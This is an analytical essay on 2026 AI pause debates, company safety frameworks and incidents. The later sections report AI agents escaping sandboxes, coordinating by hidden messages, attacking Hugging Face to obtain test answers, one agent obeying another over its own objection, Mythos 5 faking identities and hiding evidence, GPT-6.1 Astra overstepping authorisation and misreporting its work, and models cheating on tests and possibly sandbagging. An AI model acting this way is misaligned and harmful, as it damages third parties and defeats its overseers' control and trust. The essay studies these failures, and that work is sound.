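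These results are easy to misuse because Jones compared AI now with no AI at all. A 20% risk is below his 29% limit, but it would be foolish to take it this year if another year's work could reduce it to 10%. Jones acknowledged that he left out safety research and that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk further. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and counting it that way would lower the limits.

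*The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had made it miss the best length for some pauses, and that after the correction a pause was the better choice in cases he had not identified before. Calculations like this are easy to get wrong even when the assumptions are fixed.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

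Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the idea that superintelligence is dangerous, has also made a strong argument against a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but is also in danger without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a major medical advance, everyone now alive will die too.

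Bostrom assumed that people have an average of 40 years left to live. He thought superintelligence might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching superintelligence raises the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, that chance would have to be below about 33%.

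Like Jones's limits, these compare now with never. Bostrom went further and worked out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. For a danger that starts at 20%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these answers:

- If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, launch at once.
- If it removes 10% a year, wait eight months.
- If it removes 50% a year, wait 2.6 years.
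- If it removes 90% a year, wait 1.3 years.

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. For example, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting more than nine years. Waiting is pointless if the research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

Bostrom overstates the harm of a short delay. He assumed that everyone has the same constant chance of dying and lives 40 more years on average, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.73%, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With realistic death rates in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years, not eight months. A 5% risk falling at the same rate would still narrowly justify an immediate launch.

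Other assumptions change the answer less. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero again. Bostrom noted that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

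Bostrom thought the timing of a pause mattered as much as its length. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. He expected very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months of that stage, then diminishing returns. He therefore advised developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have the system and then pausing before using it widely. But this is dangerous if the system can escape during testing, as some AI agents already have.

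The most serious objection to Bostrom's argument is that he counts only people who are alive now. By that standard, a generation could reasonably risk humanity's whole future for a good enough chance of living to 1,400. Most people want their grandchildren's grandchildren to exist, even though they will never meet them. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that when future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He set that perspective aside in the new paper and said that his results did not by themselves support any particular policy.

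Critics also point out that a heart patient consents to surgery, while a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for billions of people, many of whom might refuse. Bostrom's models do not include outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines.

Doctors may also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case people could wait much longer for a safe version of it. Bostrom agreed and modelled a world in which death rates had already fallen, but did not estimate how likely that was. This gap is important because much of his case for speed depends on superintelligence being the only way to save people alive today.

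Readers can easily miss these limits. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the paper under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark did mention that it might make sense to slow down at the very end, but Bostrom had deliberately avoided making a claim as strong as that headline.

### What caution has cost the companies

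Bostrom's preferred way to pause was for a leading developer to use up some of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He worried more about government bans, which could drive the work into secret military projects or become permanent. Two leading developers slowed down voluntarily in 2026, so there is now some evidence about the downsides of such a pause.

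On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had also stopped much of its research from running code or using the internet, and was restoring each project only once it met stricter security rules. It said that this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Altman and Brockman later said that suspending training again in September had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

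OpenAI says that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. It told customers that it would not bill them for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring is expensive, but a company can pay for it without stopping work. If it reduces the danger as much as a long pause would, it is probably the better choice.

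Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies might now release models on different schedules, just as both prepared to go public. But Anthropic soon disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

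Anthropic postponed its next model for longer, by at least six weeks. It delayed pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Even so, Anthropic may be losing more than six weeks' worth of progress. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* cited a METR study which found that AI's help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals almost twelve weeks of work without AI.

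Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was supposed to start or when it will. In its October share prospectus, the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic released models in September and November, so customers had not yet lost much.

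Earlier delays may have set Anthropic back more than the six-week one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months. Tech Trenches quoted him as writing in October 2026 that keeping Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Investors took the six-week delay calmly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

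Lost leads and sales are a poor measure of how much delay harms society. If Anthropic falls six weeks behind, OpenAI may gain the customers, and patients may get new medicines almost as soon as they would have otherwise. If every developer stopped for six weeks and successful AI arrived six weeks later as a result, the harm could be much greater. At 60 million deaths a year, about 7 million people die in six weeks. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points if s is 1, or 0.008 percentage points if s is 0.1.

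A general slowdown would also expose banks that finance data centres. They expect AI companies to earn enough to keep paying for the data centres, and interest falls due whether or not the next model is ready. A few weeks' delay is unlikely to matter much, but a year or two could leave some borrowers unable to pay. Part of the banks' loss would be a gain for any new owner who bought the data centres cheaply and went on using them. But if the losses led to a banking crisis, people with no connection to AI could lose their jobs.

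### How much safety a year would buy

The most important unknown is r, the number of percentage points by which a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction. The share of deaths that AI would prevent, s, is also unknown, but it cannot be more than 1, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 changes the break-even point only tenfold. The range for r is much wider. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. If most of that risk comes from haste, a careful year might halve it, and r would be 5 points, almost seven times the break-even point even when s is 1. If safety depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a year might remove only 0.05 points, which is below the break-even point even when s is 0.1. If the careful developers stop while others continue, r could be negative.

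Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, so he rejects comparing AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, r depends on how developers use the time. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but has not said by how much.

The delays of 2026 provide some clues. Anthropic used its postponement to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which should make its models harder to steal and may make them harder to misuse. But the number of fixes doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell, because most of the flaws may have been harmless and a single remaining one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Running the same alignment tests before and after a pause would be more informative. If models misbehaved much less afterwards, and had not merely learned to recognise the tests, r would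 probably be above zero.

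## Whether company safeguards have worked

How much a year of caution improves safety depends on whether AI companies keep their promises and whether their safeguards work. A company can keep every promise and still lose control of its models, or break a promise that was not making anyone safer.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

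*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

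The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since the details could help thieves. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

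Other questions were too easy. A company could earn a point for advancing AI safety research, however little it did. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. They are better evidence of how openly companies report their work than of how safe that work is. OpenAI had the best score, and its agents broke into another company about 18 months after the scoring period ended.

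At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a more specific pledge, to publish safety frameworks. By March 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. It is easy to check that a framework exists but harder to check that a company follows it. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks.

### Anthropic rewrites its framework

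Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy linked safeguards to dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

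The policy achieved some of what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3 that having to comply had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one early round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The weak tests were a more serious lapse than the delay, which hardly mattered. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

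Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, made much larger changes:

- Pausing: Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- Theft by foreign governments: the old policy required Anthropic to protect later, more capable models against state hackers. The new one only recommends this for the whole industry.
- Automated research: the old policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The new threshold is a model that doubles the pace of AI progress.
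- Types of danger: nuclear and radiological weapons disappeared from the policy, and so did references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had only been assessing.

Anthropic changed the research threshold at a suspicious time. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks from a model that pursues its own goals. But Anthropic had already promised to write reports on those risks for its most capable models, and it published one the day it changed the threshold.

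Anthropic gave no reason for removing cyber operations from its policy. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought such operations were likely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger it had dropped from its policy, but the omission was a weakness in the policy.

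In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports explain why the company thinks it can go ahead, and they cover models it uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances. In April, Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request such a review.

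Anthropic's main reason was that it could not do everything in the old policy alone. It cited RAND research that found stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Governments had also done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. If it paused while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

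The company had also found that its thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Better evidence came from long laboratory studies, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Williams and Freund noted that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause.

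Version 3 has not solved this problem. METR estimated that AI was nearly doubling, and possibly tripling, the pace of AI research at Anthropic, but the company decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not be confident of this when the estimate was so close to a doubling. The estimate was for a slightly different, internal model, but he is right that it leaves little room for confidence. Anthropic also still makes the decision itself.

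Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach in February, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard barriers to releasing a model and would rely instead on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first, but came to see it more favourably. They pointed out that the old promise had never been as firm as it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. They concluded that it was better to be honest about this than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. Their main remaining worries were that Anthropic would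 be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return.

They are right that honesty is better than a false promise. But their argument also supports the critics, because a commitment that a company can drop once it becomes hard to keep is weakest when it is most needed. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation, and Amodei did so later in the year.

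Anthropic has slowed down more since dropping its promise to pause than it did before. It stopped training some models in the summer and postponed another in November. In April, it had changed its policy to make clear that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. The promise therefore didn't predict Anthropic's behavior well, though outsiders now have even fewer commitments to hold the company to.

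### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, some of them unreleased, could hack. The models were supposed to work in sandboxes, computer environments sealed off from other systems. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on customers' models, to see everything the models could do. The models got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

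OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to one internal research model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on them rarely gave up. Most were supposed to work alone, but they left messages for one another and divided up the work. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

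Most of these agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they expected the scoring system to check their method too. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Another agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to. Its training had led it to object without teaching it to check who could give permission.

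*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the attackers reached five customer datasets, a database, internal passwords and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it sent to users. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The break-in was serious, but it did little damage compared with what the same access could have allowed.

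Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own systems on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the Hugging Face attack the next day and publicly identified itself as responsible on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously.

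OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and others accessing the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' messages, but within days the agents had set up a new way to communicate, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

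The safeguards that OpenAI had left off might well have worked. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That second finding may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying this incident, but it still suggests that the company's worst mistake was not using the protection it already had.

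OpenAI has since isolated its tests more thoroughly and now monitors all training and testing in which capable models use tools. It is training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Staff are expected to stop the work after the most serious kind of alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that on 28 August, after meeting the new requirements, it restarted the large training run it had put on hold.

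On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. The new monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much better than in July, but the response was still slow and the network restrictions had failed again.

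Meta reported that its models had also escaped from sandboxes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A later search brought the total to four. In all four cases, according to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. This partly excuses Claude but not Anthropic, which had the evidence in its files and looked for it only after a competitor's accident.

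### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but cannot ban them, also had an accident that month. It had given agents a hacking challenge with internet access, since a real attacker would have that too, and ran it 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

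Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities, which Anthropic judged to be severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). The model used the identities to persuade people to approve its code, then tried to hide the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The UK AI Security Institute said it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

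In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute said that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario to test whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation. The model did not attack less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, though it often described attacking as harmful when researchers asked it separately. This is more worrying than Anthropic's four incidents, because better information would not have prevented the attack. But all 122 runs used the same challenge, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

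The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. The accident also shows a limit of outside evaluation, since independent testers can themselves lose control of a dangerous model.

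### A shelved model and a much better score

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

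GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that Jain found it hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. Customers want persistence, but persistence at impossible tasks also led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI dropped a planned product because of a test result, as supporters of responsible development say companies will.

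The decision looks less reassuring given how a model OpenAI had already released behaved in tests. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. Although OpenAI's standards stopped one model, two of its models in a row had become worse at staying within limits.

By contrast, Anthropic's newer models broke out of a test sandbox less often than its older ones. The company made the sandbox deliberately weak and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios. Most could be solved only by escaping, so the models had to choose between failing and breaking the rules, much as OpenAI's agents had. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the figure was 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude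 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

This is the best evidence so far that developers can correct dangerous behaviour while making a model more capable. Mythos 5.2 is also better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, so a reduced ability to escape does not explain its better behaviour. Two other recent Claude models scored 3.3% and 5.1%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, tentatively agreed. Still, 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is more than 50, and the attack on Hugging Face was a single incident.

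### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases when the UK institute tested its alignment. A score of 3.1% could result from the model having learned to respect limits in general, or only when it thinks someone is checking.

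Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company warned in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can measure. A model could also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or avoid closer monitoring.

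A model's suspicion that its situation is fake can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks everything around it is fake has less reason to worry about breaking things. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it attacked real systems. Some misbehaviour in tests may therefore exaggerate what a model would do if it believed the victims were real. Researchers do not know how large either effect is.

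Developers can also watch what a model does in ordinary use, but this is becoming harder too. Monitors often work by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's repairs after July depend heavily on this kind of monitoring. It caught the September incident in 15 minutes, but it may not work as well on later models.

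### Two readings of the same incidents

People who favour careful development can see the incidents of 2026 as recoverable failures. No one is known to have been physically hurt, Hugging Face contained the attack, and investigators found ordinary causes, such as monitors nobody had switched on and a test someone had connected to the internet by mistake. The companies published what they learned, and others used it to find their own mistakes, which is much the same way aviation became safe.

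An earlier study by the UK institute supports this reading. The institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating, but the more capable models did not cheat more often, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The institute thought the difference in how often the models cheated came mostly from how developers had trained and aligned each one. If so, developers can reduce cheating without making their models less capable, as Anthropic seems to have done.

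People who want a slowdown see the same incidents as warnings of larger ones. OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and Amodei made it one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Hugging Face noticed the attack before the developer did, the first fixes held for only days, and another agent got past its restrictions in September. A more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats, even if it cheats no more often. The UK institute also warned that such models might find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide their cheating. When its researchers asked models about their cheating, the models both admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time.

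The two sides disagree about whether safeguards will improve faster than the models they have to contain. Another small incident would not settle the argument, because both sides expect more of them. The year without a catastrophe does not settle it either, since those who want a slowdown are mostly worried about models more capable than today's.

The case that failures are recoverable will be much stronger if the next few generations of models cause smaller incidents, and developers catch them within minutes and stop them before they reach anyone else. The incidents of 2026 will look like warnings if developers keep learning about attacks from the victims, or if the same kind of escape recurs after each repair and does more damage.

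A more direct test would measure how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out when it does not suspect that it is being tested. Researchers could build scenarios from records of ordinary work, or try to suppress the model's suspicion by altering its internal workings. A rate that stayed near 3% would suggest that Anthropic had fixed most of the problem, while a rise back towards 39% would suggest that the model had mainly learned to behave when it suspects a test. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run this test if Anthropic gave them enough access.
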